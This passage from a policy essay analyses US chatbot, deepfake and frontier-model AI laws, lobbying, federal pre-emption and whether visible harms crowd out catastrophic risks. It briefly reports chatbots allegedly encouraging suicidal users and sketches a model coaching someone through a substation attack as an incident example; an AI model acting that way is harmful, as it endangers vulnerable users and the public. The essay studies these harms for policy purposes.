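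Researchers could already repeat the 2024 experiment on several platforms, using the new removal forms, and find out within a month whether the platforms meet the deadline. Including cropped copies would show how platforms interpret "identical", and requesting the removal of plainly lawful pictures would show how easily someone could abuse the system.

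## Why these bills pass quickly and come out narrow

AB 1064, the chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, once also restricted the use of children's information to train AI, protected whistleblowers and applied to a wider class of "covered products". On 5 September that year the Senate removed all three provisions, leaving only a rule on companion chatbots, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature (2025). The Raines had sued OpenAI ten days earlier. The analysis gives no reason for the cuts, and industry opposition probably mattered more than the lawsuit. But the remaining bill covered little beyond the kind of harm then in the news.

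### What a quick law needs

The chatbot and deepfake bills that passed quickly had a sympathetic victim, a named wrongdoer, an existing draft, support in both parties and a cost that industry could bear. Each of these makes a bill easier to vote for and tends to narrow it.

Few legislators will oppose a bill named after a dead 16-year-old, but such a bill mostly protects children. The analysis of SB 1119 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) lists the case of a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide after a four-hour conversation in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged him. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, asked legislators to extend the bill to users of all ages. The legislators let companies apply the protections to everyone but did not require it.

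A named company gives legislators somebody to regulate, and their rules tend to focus on that company's product. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general asked 13 AI companies for 16 safeguards. Several concerned how the companies are run, such as separating safety decisions from revenue decisions and protecting employees who raise concerns. Neither was in SB 1119 when the committee examined it in July 2026. Both would have helped with many AI risks, whereas a rule on chatbots flattering children addresses only one.

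Starting from an existing draft saves months of work, but the new law keeps that draft's limits. The TAKE IT DOWN Act took its definition of an intimate image from a 2022 law, so it misses most fake bikini pictures. California's SB 1119, one of the strictest chatbot laws in the country, drew on a proposed ballot measure that OpenAI had helped write. California voters can pass laws directly, and in January 2026 OpenAI and the child-safety group Common Sense Media merged their competing proposals for a measure on chatbots, as KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner* reported. They halted the effort after other advocacy groups objected to a company writing its own rules, and legislators then used the measure's framework for the bill.

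Bills win support from both parties partly by leaving out what the parties disagree on. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covered only intimate images and passed, while Clarke's deepfake bills, which covered political fakes, failed. But support from both parties does not guarantee passage. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously in April 2026, but the full Senate had still not voted on it in June, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

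The burden on companies best explains why Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. Wolffe reported in *Following teen suicides, companion chatbots will need to refer CA users* that the Computer and Communications Industry Association warned AB 1064 would "strongly disincentivize" companies from offering chatbots to minors. According to LAist, the same group accepted the amended SB 243 because it avoided "an overbroad ban on AI products".

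A costly bill can still pass. Newsom signed a law the same day as Adam's Law that requires social media companies to either drop features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or exclude those users, Lecher reported. But the social media law came many years after parents began to worry about social media. Regret over that delay helped motivate the chatbot law, which Padilla said would prevent "another repeat of the social media disaster", according to the California State Senate.

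Bills that have not become law are a better test of these conditions than the few that have, because it is easy to find common features in a handful of laws. AB 1064 met four of the five conditions but imposed too heavy a burden. The DEFIANCE Act meets all five and is still waiting for a House vote, so a bill also needs the support of the people who control the calendar.

### What changed during the negotiations

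Early versions of SB 243 required outside audits. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, told the Assembly committee that legislators had "explicitly removed" this requirement "following industry engagement" over its costs and the risk of exposing company secrets.

The wording of some laws also limits their reach. SB 243's protections for minors depend on a company knowing a user's age. A deepfake law that Newsom signed the same day lets victims seek up to $250,000 from third parties who help distribute sexual deepfakes, but only from those who do so "knowingly" (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

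The state's pediatricians' association joined Common Sense Media and the Tech Oversight Project in withdrawing support for SB 243. Sacha Haworth of Tech Oversight objected especially to the July 2027 date for the first annual reports, telling Wolffe, "Kids are dying now."

In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto of AB 1064 on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign." The group had sponsored the bill and was not neutral, but Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, also thought the governor had largely sided with companies that lobbied aggressively. Neither account proves that lobbying changed Newsom's mind, and his stated concern that the bill could lead to a total ban was reasonable given its text.

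Lobbying also weakens laws that don't follow a tragedy. SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk, lost provisions in the same way, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025).

SB 1119 changed in both directions between the version that the committee examined in July 2026 and the signed text on GovBuddy.

| Subject | July version | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
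| Alert to a linked parent | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk of harm | For a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, an alert or direct access to a helpline |
| Audits | Every year, with all reports going to the attorney general | Every two years from 2029, with full reports only "for cause" |
| Saved conversations | Deleted within 48 hours unless a parent agrees to chatbot memory | Memory off by default, but older teenagers can resume past chats |
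| Push notifications | Off during certain hours | Off unless a parent turns them on |
| Simulated romantic interest | No specific rule | Companies must take reasonable measures to prevent it |

The bill came to prohibit more chatbot behavior toward children but require less outside scrutiny of the company. Industry groups were not responsible for every change. Oakland Privacy had recommended audits every two years, and two children's groups wanted the bill to include language from New York's, which restricts simulated relationships. One of them, the Children's Advocacy Institute, had opposed the bill in April, according to a Senate analysis from the California Legislature (2026), but by July it was offering to support the bill in return for amendments.

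Some of the apparent concessions may help families. A rule deleting chats within 48 hours would have protected children's privacy but also destroyed the kind of transcripts that the Raines' lawsuit relies on. The signed law instead makes companies keep, for at least three years, records of conversations that show serious self-harm or a risk of it.

TechNet also complained that SB 1119 would overlap with SB 243, and the final bill deleted SB 243's duties toward known minors. This is probably why the law leaves children with less specific protection in the first half of 2027.

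### Two readings of OpenAI's support

In the last week of August 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to speak to Newsom about SB 1119, according to a Politico report cited in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*. That Friday, 28 August, legislators amended the bill, in part to narrow the situations in which families can sue. In a letter to Newsom dated the same day, OpenAI (2026) "strongly supports" the bill. There is no proof of a bargain, though the timing looks like one. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men spoke directly that week, and Politico could not establish whether Altman had any part in the amendment.

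One reading is that OpenAI cooperated responsibly. It endorsed independent audits, which TechNet was still fighting in July, and its published rules for teenagers already prohibited romantic engagement and encouraging emotional dependence. Legislators can hardly write workable rules for a technology without talking to the people who build it. According to *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI says its role in the talks was to explain how its models work, and that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

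The less flattering reading is that OpenAI backed the least burdensome rule it could get. Its lobbyists had opposed AB 1064 the year before, and in 2025 its policy chief, Chris Lehane, wrote sympathetically about a federal moratorium on state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had personally given tens of millions of dollars to a political group that opposed such laws. By the time OpenAI endorsed SB 1119, the alternatives included another bill like AB 1064 and a harsher ballot measure. OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT for Teens ten days before the date of its letter, so it had already paid for many of the required safeguards, which smaller competitors may not have done.

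These readings are compatible, since a company can sincerely support a safeguard it has already built. OpenAI's support would reveal more about its motives if the rule forced it to change a product against its interests. It did not have to accept such a rule on chatbot memory. OpenAI called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers in its letter, and the final text leaves more room for it than the July version did.

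Other companies bargained too. Forlini reported that Anthropic negotiated its way out of most of the law because it does not allow users under 18. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that such companies only have to check ages and publish a description of how they do it. The exemption is sensible for a law about children, but it also left one fewer company with a reason to fight the bill.

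### Pre-emption and the exemption for child safety

Congress can override any of these state laws, and it came close in 2025. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. To win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, Ted Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt child-safety laws, provided they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn then decided the exemption was too weak and abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

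That December, President Trump tried another route by signing an executive order. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws and to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

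The exemption covered only the proposed bill, so the order still let the task force sue over a chatbot law, although a law named after a dead teenager would probably not be its first target. The exemption also did not mention adults. SB 243's suicide protocol protects users of every age, and most state laws on sexual deepfakes protect adult women too, so a narrow definition of "child safety" could leave parts of both outside the exemption.

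*White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the White House went further and offered to back federal age verification and two pending bills if Congress blocked state AI laws. The bills were the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give online platforms duties toward minors, and the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI copies of their voice and likeness.

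The same month, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) describes the proposal as targeting state laws on AI development. Such an override would threaten SB 53, which governs how developers manage the dangers of frontier models, more directly than it would threaten a rule on what a chatbot may say to a child.

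Exempting child-safety laws from a ban probably leaves other AI laws more exposed. In 2025 Blackburn and the children's groups had to defeat the whole ban to protect the laws they cared about, which protected the other laws too. With a reliable exemption, they would have less reason to fight a ban, and laws on catastrophic risk have no comparable group of bereaved parents to defend them.

But a federal law that overrides state AI laws can include protections of its own. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting such a bill in September 2026. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe models, which California cannot do under SB 53. The negotiators had not published any text and still disagreed about how much power the government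 should have. If Congress overrides the state laws first and leaves the federal duties for later, there could be years with neither state nor federal protections.

### Whether a crisis is a good time to legislate

Scholars of financial regulation have argued for two decades about laws passed after disasters. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, began the modern dispute in 2005 with a study of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed the act in July 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, by votes of 423 to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. Romano found that several of its main rules were older proposals that advocates had kept ready, and that Congress had hardly examined the evidence on them. For example, the act restricted the consulting auditors could do for their clients, although most studies had found no link between such consulting and worse audits. Romano later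 proposed that crisis laws should expire after a few years unless Congress reviews and renews them.

SB 243's break reminder for minors fits Romano's criticism well. New York had already adopted a reminder every three hours that a chatbot is not human, so the remedy was ready-made, and there was little evidence that it would help. California replaced the three-hour rule within a year, without an expiry date to force the change. TechNet complained, correctly, that there was "no empirical record" showing whether SB 243 worked. The quick replacement contradicts Romano's fear that hasty rules would become almost impossible to remove. However, legislators kept a vaguer duty to give periodic reminders, still without testing it.

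John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied to Romano and other critics in 2012. He argued that investors are numerous and poorly organized, while banks are few and have a lot at stake in every rule, so the banks usually win. Only a crisis makes the public angry enough to overcome them. Once the anger fades, the industry gets the rules weakened through amendments, exemptions and slow enforcement. Coffee called this cycle the "regulatory sine curve". On this view, an expiry date would help the industry, because the law would come up for renewal after the public had stopped paying attention.

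The audit clause in Adam's Law partly fits Coffee's account. Companies got audits removed from SB 243, and legislators restored them only after the Raine case had become famous. But Coffee expects laws to be weakened after attention fades, and much of the weakening here happened while attention was high. Chatbot deaths were already in the news the year the audits were dropped from SB 243, and legislators halved the frequency of the new audits the same summer they named the law after Adam Raine. The opposition was also less united than the banks in Coffee's account, since OpenAI endorsed the audits. The period before the first audits fall due in 2029 will test his prediction better. In its letter, OpenAI already looks forward to "opportunities to improve key provisions" as the law takes effect.

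Researchers have studied older laws named after victims, and their findings are mostly discouraging. New Jersey passed Megan's Law, which tells residents about sex offenders living nearby, about three months after a neighbor murdered seven-year-old Megan Kanka in 1994. In 2011 the economists J.J. Prescott and Jonah Rockoff compared 15 states and found that making offenders register with the police seemed to reduce sex crimes. Publishing offenders' names may have deterred some first offenses, but seemed to make people already on the register more likely to offend again. Timothy Griffin and Monica Miller studied AMBER Alerts, public appeals named after a murdered Texas girl, and concluded that they rarely save children from the most dangerous abductors, who usually act within hours. They called such measures "crime control theater", meaning policies that appear to deal with a frightening crime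 but do little about it.

The parental alert in Adam's Law partly deserves that label, because companies can offer a helpline instead. But the comparison with sex offender laws fails in other ways. Sex offenders have no lobbyists, so laws against them tend to be broad and harsh, whereas the companies that Adam's Law regulates helped negotiate its terms. Prescott and Rockoff's results also suggest that information helps most when it reaches somebody who can act on it, as the police can with a register, and a parent can often act on a warning that a child is suicidal. Their research therefore supports a firmer alert, with an exception for dangerous homes, more than it supports having no alert.

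## Whether visible harms crowd out catastrophic risks

A law on how chatbots talk to children does little about AI-assisted weapons or systems that escape human control. Some people who worry about those dangers think such a law also makes them harder to address. Leicht made this case in *AI & Child Safety*, soon after the Raines sued OpenAI. He saw the lawsuit as a rare chance to decide how governments should regulate advanced AI, and feared that lawmakers would waste it on age checks and special settings for children. He argued that companies would welcome such rules because they expect a narrow fix to end the political pressure on them. The rules would also let a company blame the parents if a teenager got around an age check and came to harm.

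Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has a milder worry. In Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, he welcomed the attention to children but feared "a patchwork of different laws targeting different risks in different ways".

The argument is strongest when combined with Birkland's and Kingdon's theories. Lawmakers seldom act without a focusing event, and for a catastrophic risk the first such event could be the catastrophe itself. People who want to prevent one may therefore depend on policy windows that smaller harms open. If each window closes after a single narrow law, passing even a good chatbot law means losing a chance to address catastrophic risks.

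Crowding out could happen in at least four ways, and each should leave different evidence:

- People may have a limited capacity for worry. Those who hear about chatbot suicides should then become less worried about AI-assisted pandemics.
- News outlets have limited space and staff. Coverage of catastrophic risks should then fall when a chatbot story breaks.
- Legislatures have limited time. Frontier-model bills should then become rarer, or fail more often, in sessions full of chatbot and deepfake bills.
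- Lawmakers who have passed one AI law may feel they have done their part and can take the political credit. They should then be less likely to pass a frontier law afterwards.

### Public worry

The psychologist Elke Weber popularized the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". Weber (2006) describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated, from 0 to 10, how much they worried about the weather, politics and prices. When they received a forecast of bad weather, they worried more about the weather and less about politics, although the political situation had not changed.

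The COVID-19 pandemic was a much larger test. If worry is limited, a deadly new disease should have made people less concerned about climate change. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious they considered climate change showed no significant change. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell very slightly, by 0.10 on a five-point scale (0.09 standard deviations). After three months of lockdown, 55% still called climate change the bigger future threat to the world, while 33% chose COVID-19.

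These results don't completely rule out a limited pool. Climate protests and Australian wildfires were in the news between the two surveys and may have offset some of the pandemic's effect. But Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, using data from the United States, Italy and China. As worry about COVID-19 rose, people paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. An early version, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (2020), found that people who became more worried about the disease also tended to become more worried about the climate. Weber, the person best known for the idea of a finite pool of worry, was one of the researchers.

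The best evidence on AI comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI causing a catastrophe, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated various effects of AI.

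In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. The second experiment came closest to showing a distraction effect. People who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of comparisons. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

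Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. Leicht's concern about chatbot laws is the reverse, that a present harm distracts from larger ones. Their result is still relevant, because if people have a fixed capacity for worry, either concern would displace the other. But the effect could be one-sided, since participants thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, and a strong worry may displace a weak one more easily than the reverse. The study's headlines also covered subjects such as bias and misinformation, which are less upsetting than a child's death.

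Hoes and Gilardi's public data could help settle the question. One group read only about immediate harms, so researchers could check whether it rated existential risks lower than the control group did. A new experiment using the Raine case would be better, preferably with a second survey a few weeks later, since five headlines are a weak substitute for months of news.

Even if chatbot stories did reduce worry about catastrophe, that worry may not have been creating much political pressure. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group. The paper argues that campaigns on everyday concerns can create public demand for broader controls on AI. That is plausible, but the message test can't show it, and parents who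 join a campaign over chatbots may leave once a chatbot law passes.

### News coverage

Attention seems to be much more limited than worry. In Evensen and colleagues' collection of about 124 million British tweets, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the following months. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined links that Americans posted on Facebook. The typical daily share that mentioned climate change or global warming fell from 0.25% to 0.05%. The number of such links also fell, so the drop was not just due to people posting more about other things.

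If attention to AI works the same way, a chatbot lawsuit could push catastrophic risks out of the news without making anyone less worried about them. Lawmakers would then hear less about those risks from journalists and voters. This is the most credible version of the crowding-out claim so far, but the pandemic evidence also suggests two reasons the effect may be small.

A big story can displace some subjects while drawing attention to related ones. Sisco and colleagues found that coverage of climate change and terrorism fell as coverage of COVID-19 rose, but coverage of unemployment and the economy increased, presumably because the pandemic was hurting the economy. Chatbot deaths and catastrophic AI risks are also related, since both involve some of the same companies and raise the question of whether those companies test their products properly. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media told Transformer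 that concern about children had made safety part of a conversation about AI that had focused on beating China.

Large stories also draw attention from many subjects. From March to August 2020, about 1.5% of the British tweets contained "covid", while the share containing "climate" was about 0.08 percentage points lower than before. Even if every lost climate tweet became a COVID-19 tweet, those would make up only about 5% of the COVID-19 tweets. A chatbot lawsuit is a far smaller story than a pandemic, and without it, most of its readers would probably have read about something other than AI.

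Coverage of catastrophic risks may fall more among reporters who cover only AI, because lawsuits take up time they could otherwise spend on topics such as biological weapons. A direct test would be to count articles about catastrophic AI risks in the weeks before and after 26 August 2025, when the Raines sued, and compare specialist reporters with other reporters.

Spisak and colleagues also found that climate change regained some attention in autumn 2020, during record wildfires in the American West. This suggests that a subject can regain news coverage when events draw attention to it. Catastrophic AI risks had few such events before 2026, so people concerned about them often went to politicians directly. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI used warnings about extinction to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians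 to back AI safety measures publicly. A busy news week affects such private meetings less than it would affect a public campaign.

### Legislative time

American states have produced enough AI bills for a rough comparison by subject. Legislators introduced more than 600 in 2024 and about 1,200 in 2025, according to MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) covers a narrower set of 210 bills from 2025. It puts 3.8% of them (about eight bills) in the chatbot category and 2.9% (about six) under frontier or foundation models.

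Early in 2026, the same organization was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states (*The Chatbot Moment*, 2026). By July, legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots but only a handful resembling the frontier laws of California and New York (Brennen, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, 2026). The number of frontier bills therefore stayed low in both years, while chatbot bills increased more than tenfold.

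The table shows how many bills became law. The overall total for 2024 is from MultiState, and the overall total for 2025 is from *State Technology Policy Report 2025* (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025). The deepfake figure is from the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, and includes laws on fraud as well as harassment.

| State laws | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
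| All AI laws | Nearly 100 | 159 | 109 |
| Companion chatbots | None | 2 | 14 |
| Frontier models | None; Newsom vetoed California's bill | 2 | None; Illinois's bill had passed the legislature |
| Deepfakes | No comparable count | New laws in 15 states | No comparable count |

Frontier laws have always been too rare to show much about whether chatbot laws crowded them out. Chatbot laws multiplied while frontier laws stalled, but the stall was only the difference between two frontier laws in a year and one awaiting a signature. States also passed no frontier law in 2024, when they were not passing chatbot laws either. In 2026, Connecticut did enact one part of the frontier laws, protection for whistleblowers at AI developers. Illinois's bill was stricter than the earlier laws because it required yearly outside audits (Duball and White, 2026, *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line*).

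Another reason the two subjects fared so differently is that a frontier law in one large state affects the few companies that build such models wherever they are, so other states gain less by copying it. OpenAI called this a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for the country, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). But this is partly true of chatbot laws too, and 14 states still passed them.

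Pressure from Washington probably mattered more. In December 2025, President Trump issued an order that proposed overriding state AI laws except those on child safety, which gave state legislators a reason to regulate chatbots rather than frontier models. Brennen thinks the order may have influenced which laws states passed, though he expects child safety would have drawn a lot of attention anyway. Earlier federal pressure seems to have had the opposite effect. Brennen and colleagues credit the 2025 attempt to ban state AI laws with starting several efforts to regulate AI in Democratic states, including New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act.

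#### What lost ground in 2026

States may have a rough limit on how many AI laws they can pass in a session. They had enacted 121 by 1 July 2025 and 109 by the same date in 2026. Of the two 2025 chatbot laws, only New York's companion law was signed or in force by July 2025. The 2026 count includes 14 new chatbot laws, so laws on other AI subjects fell from about 120 to 95. The new chatbot laws could have replaced some of those, but fewer states passed any AI law at all, which may account for much of the drop.

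Efforts to pass broad laws against algorithmic discrimination, such as biased hiring software, clearly weakened. Brennen describes their "near total collapse" in 2026, when Colorado greatly narrowed the law it had passed two years earlier. The decline began before the rush of chatbot laws, since dozens of discrimination bills had failed in 2025, and Brennen and colleagues attribute it partly to the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programs. But if chatbot laws displaced anything, they more likely displaced these bills than frontier bills, because biased hiring software, like emotion-recognition software, harms people who may never find out.

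Lawmakers' hopes for AI may crowd out concern about catastrophic risks more than chatbot harms do. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The committees consistently emphasized AI's benefits more than its risks, and their discussions of risk tended to be brief and vague. A legislator who sees AI mainly as a source of jobs has a reason to avoid rules on frontier AI even in a year with no chatbot bills.

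### California's paired laws

California is the best place to look for direct competition, because the same legislators dealt with both subjects in the same weeks.

| Year | Broader AI law | Child-safety law | Gap between signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | SB 53, on frontier models, 29 September | SB 243, on companion chatbots, 13 October | 14 days |
| 2026 | SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditors, 9 September | SB 1119, Adam's Law, 10 September | 1 day |

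The strict form of the crowding-out claim is that a legislature busy with a visible harm will fail to act on the larger risk. California acted on both in 2025, while the Raine lawsuit was in the news. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) lists the dates for 2025, and Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) covers the auditor laws.

The strict claim looks even weaker given the events of the previous year. Newsom vetoed a broader frontier bill in September 2024, a few weeks before Megan Garcia sued Character.AI. He signed SB 53 a year later, after chatbot deaths had become a national story. The deaths did not prevent California from passing its first frontier law. They may not have helped it pass either, since SB 53 was lighter than the vetoed bill and Newsom had commissioned an expert report on the subject after the veto.

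California enacted both a frontier law, SB 53, and a chatbot law in 2025, but that doesn't show what the legislature would have done without the chatbot deaths. The table would look the same whether the deaths had left legislators less time for SB 53 and led them to drop its requirement for independent audits, or public anger over the deaths had saved the bill from failing.

The short gaps between signatures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because California's legislature passes most of its bills in the last days of a session and the governor then signs many unrelated laws close together. The 2026 pair is weaker evidence than the 2025 pair because the auditor laws apply to AI audits under state law generally, not to catastrophic risk specifically.

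Interviews and drafts might show whether SB 53's supporters gave up provisions for lack of committee time or in return for votes on SB 243. But the opponents whose objections led to the cuts would probably have objected even without competing bills like SB 243.

### Political credit

Weber also described a "single action bias", the tendency to take one step against a danger and then stop, even when several steps would be better. Radiologists who find one abnormality on an X-ray often stop looking and miss others. Farmers worried about climate change in the early 1990s tended to change how they farmed or sold their crops, or to lobby the government, but hardly ever did more than one of these three things. Weber thinks the first action removes the feeling of danger that prompted it.

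Some of the evidence on farmers has a simpler explanation. In one study, farmers who could store grain were less likely to have signed up for crop insurance (a correlation of −0.47). But a farmer with a full grain store has less need for insurance, so skipping it could be sensible. A chatbot law doesn't reduce the need for a frontier law in the same way, because it does nothing to prevent an AI-assisted attack. A legislator who stopped after the chatbot law would be a much clearer example of the bias.

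The legislators most involved with AI have kept writing bills about it. New York adopted its rules on companion chatbots in May 2025 and enacted the RAISE Act later that year. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, then sponsored the 2026 bill restricting chatbots for minors. In California, Padilla was working on a stricter chatbot bill within months of passing SB 243. Passing one AI law seems to have encouraged these legislators to write another, perhaps because it brought them expertise and publicity.

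They are unusual, though. Most legislators only vote on AI bills, and after voting for a law named after a dead child, they can tell constituents that they have acted on AI. California and New York also have large professional staffs, which help them pass several kinds of AI law. We can infer little from their record about a part-time legislature that may take up AI once in a session.

The 14 states that passed chatbot laws in the first half of 2026 will provide a better test. If political credit matters, their legislators should introduce fewer frontier bills in 2027 and 2028 than legislators in similar states without a chatbot law. Governors' speeches may also provide evidence, because a governor who mentions only the chatbot law when asked about AI safety is using it as Leicht feared.

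Leicht's prediction about companies is harder to judge. He expected them to support narrow child-safety rules to relieve pressure for broader ones, and OpenAI did endorse Adam's Law. But according to Engine, OpenAI also endorsed Illinois's frontier bill, and Xinhua reported that it supported California's auditor laws and asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. OpenAI would not have needed to do this if it only wanted to divert attention from frontier regulation. It may have preferred rules it could influence to stricter ones later, or a single federal law to many state laws.

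### The opposite complaint

For years, the more common complaint was that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI is already causing. In 2023 *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. A writer in Undark suggested that AI companies have a commercial motive for such talk, because warning about a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with present harms. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued that superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models urgently need regulation. They take long-term risks seriously and object mainly to the emphasis on speculative systems.

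The complaint had some basis in 2023. Existential risk was discussed at the White House and in Downing Street, and the British government held an international summit on AI safety that November. Ministers who spend a month preparing for a summit on future dangers have less time for biased software or sexual deepfakes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are strong evidence that such talk does not make the public care less about present harms, but the experiments did not cover ministers, officials or budgets.

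State lawmaking since then gives the complaint little support. Legislatures have passed many more laws on chatbots and deepfakes than on frontier models, and the frontier laws apply to only a few companies. Algorithmic discrimination did lose ground, but frontier bills were so rare that they can hardly have been the cause.

People focused on visible harms and people focused on catastrophic risks have each tended to assume that they lose when the other group gains. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, argued that the conflict between them is exaggerated and could weaken both. If researchers compete for policymakers' attention as though it were fixed, policymakers may start to see them as rival interest groups and trust neither. Stix and Maas point to nanotechnology in the early 2000s, when a public quarrel between two prominent scientists made a complicated field look like a simple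 dispute and may have reduced its political influence. By contrast, scientists who agreed on specific goals for controlling missile defenses helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Stix and Maas recommend an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do but disagree about why. The term comes from constitutional law. Supporters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for example, did not need a shared theory of where rights come from. Independent safety testing is an obvious candidate for such an agreement on AI. Weiss wants it because children use chatbots, and compares it to testing car seats before they are sold. Someone worried about biological weapons could support the same requirement without caring much about companion chatbots.

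Such agreements are harder to reach when lawmakers have to decide which companies to cover. Parents may worry most about a small companion app whose model could not help anyone build a weapon. For catastrophic risk, the priority is the few developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic, which Adam's Law mostly exempts. If there are too few qualified auditors for both groups, someone has to decide which companies they examine first.

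## Whether targeted laws build capacity for larger risks

A shortage of auditors is also a reason to start training them early. A government has to hire specialists, settle what counts as evidence and learn how AI companies work before a catastrophe, because it can't do so in the weeks afterward. Voters seldom demand money for preventing something that has never happened, but they do demand protection from chatbots that harm children. Complaints about chatbots also arrive all the time, so they give officials more regular practice than rare disasters would.

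Anthropic made a similar case in 2024, in a statement quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The company argued that outside testing of current AI systems would help with present problems while "providing infrastructure we can use for the systems of the future". If this is right, we would expect governments that gain powers and staff because of chatbots and deepfakes to use them later in work on frontier models.

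### Information duties

SB 243 requires chatbot companies to tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they make. Those counts may help the office judge a suicide protocol, but they don't show whether a company's model could help someone make a virus more contagious, and the office has no reason to employ anyone who could find out. Much of what a regulator learns is specific to one harm and may never help it regulate larger risks.

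A reporting system for the largest risks would look quite different. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, designed one by copying American rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. It would work as follows:

1. Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. One claim might be that it cannot help a technically skilled person with no security training attack the electricity grid.
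2. Any event that weakens one of these claims counts as an incident. If the developer finds its model coaching someone through an attack on a substation, it must report this even if the attack fails.
3. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of the discovery, and the agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary.
4. The agency investigates the cause, with access to the model and to internal documents, and can order all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

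Nuclear plants already report near misses like this. In 2024 one American operator had to notify the regulator that a secondary containment facility had been out of action for eight hours, even with no sign of a meltdown. Ortega acknowledges that developers could respond to the proposal by making fewer claims, to have fewer incidents to report. The agency might therefore have to review each case before release.

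| | Ortega's proposal | SB 243 and Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| What leads to a report | Any event that weakens a safety claim | The calendar, or a completed audit |
| Deadline | 24 hours | Once a year for referrals; 30 business days for an audit summary |
| Who receives it | An agency that can coordinate an emergency response | Office of Suicide Prevention; attorney general |
| Power to investigate | Access to the model and documents | The attorney general can demand the full audit report "for cause" |
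| Power to order fixes | At every relevant developer | Through a court, against a company that broke the law |

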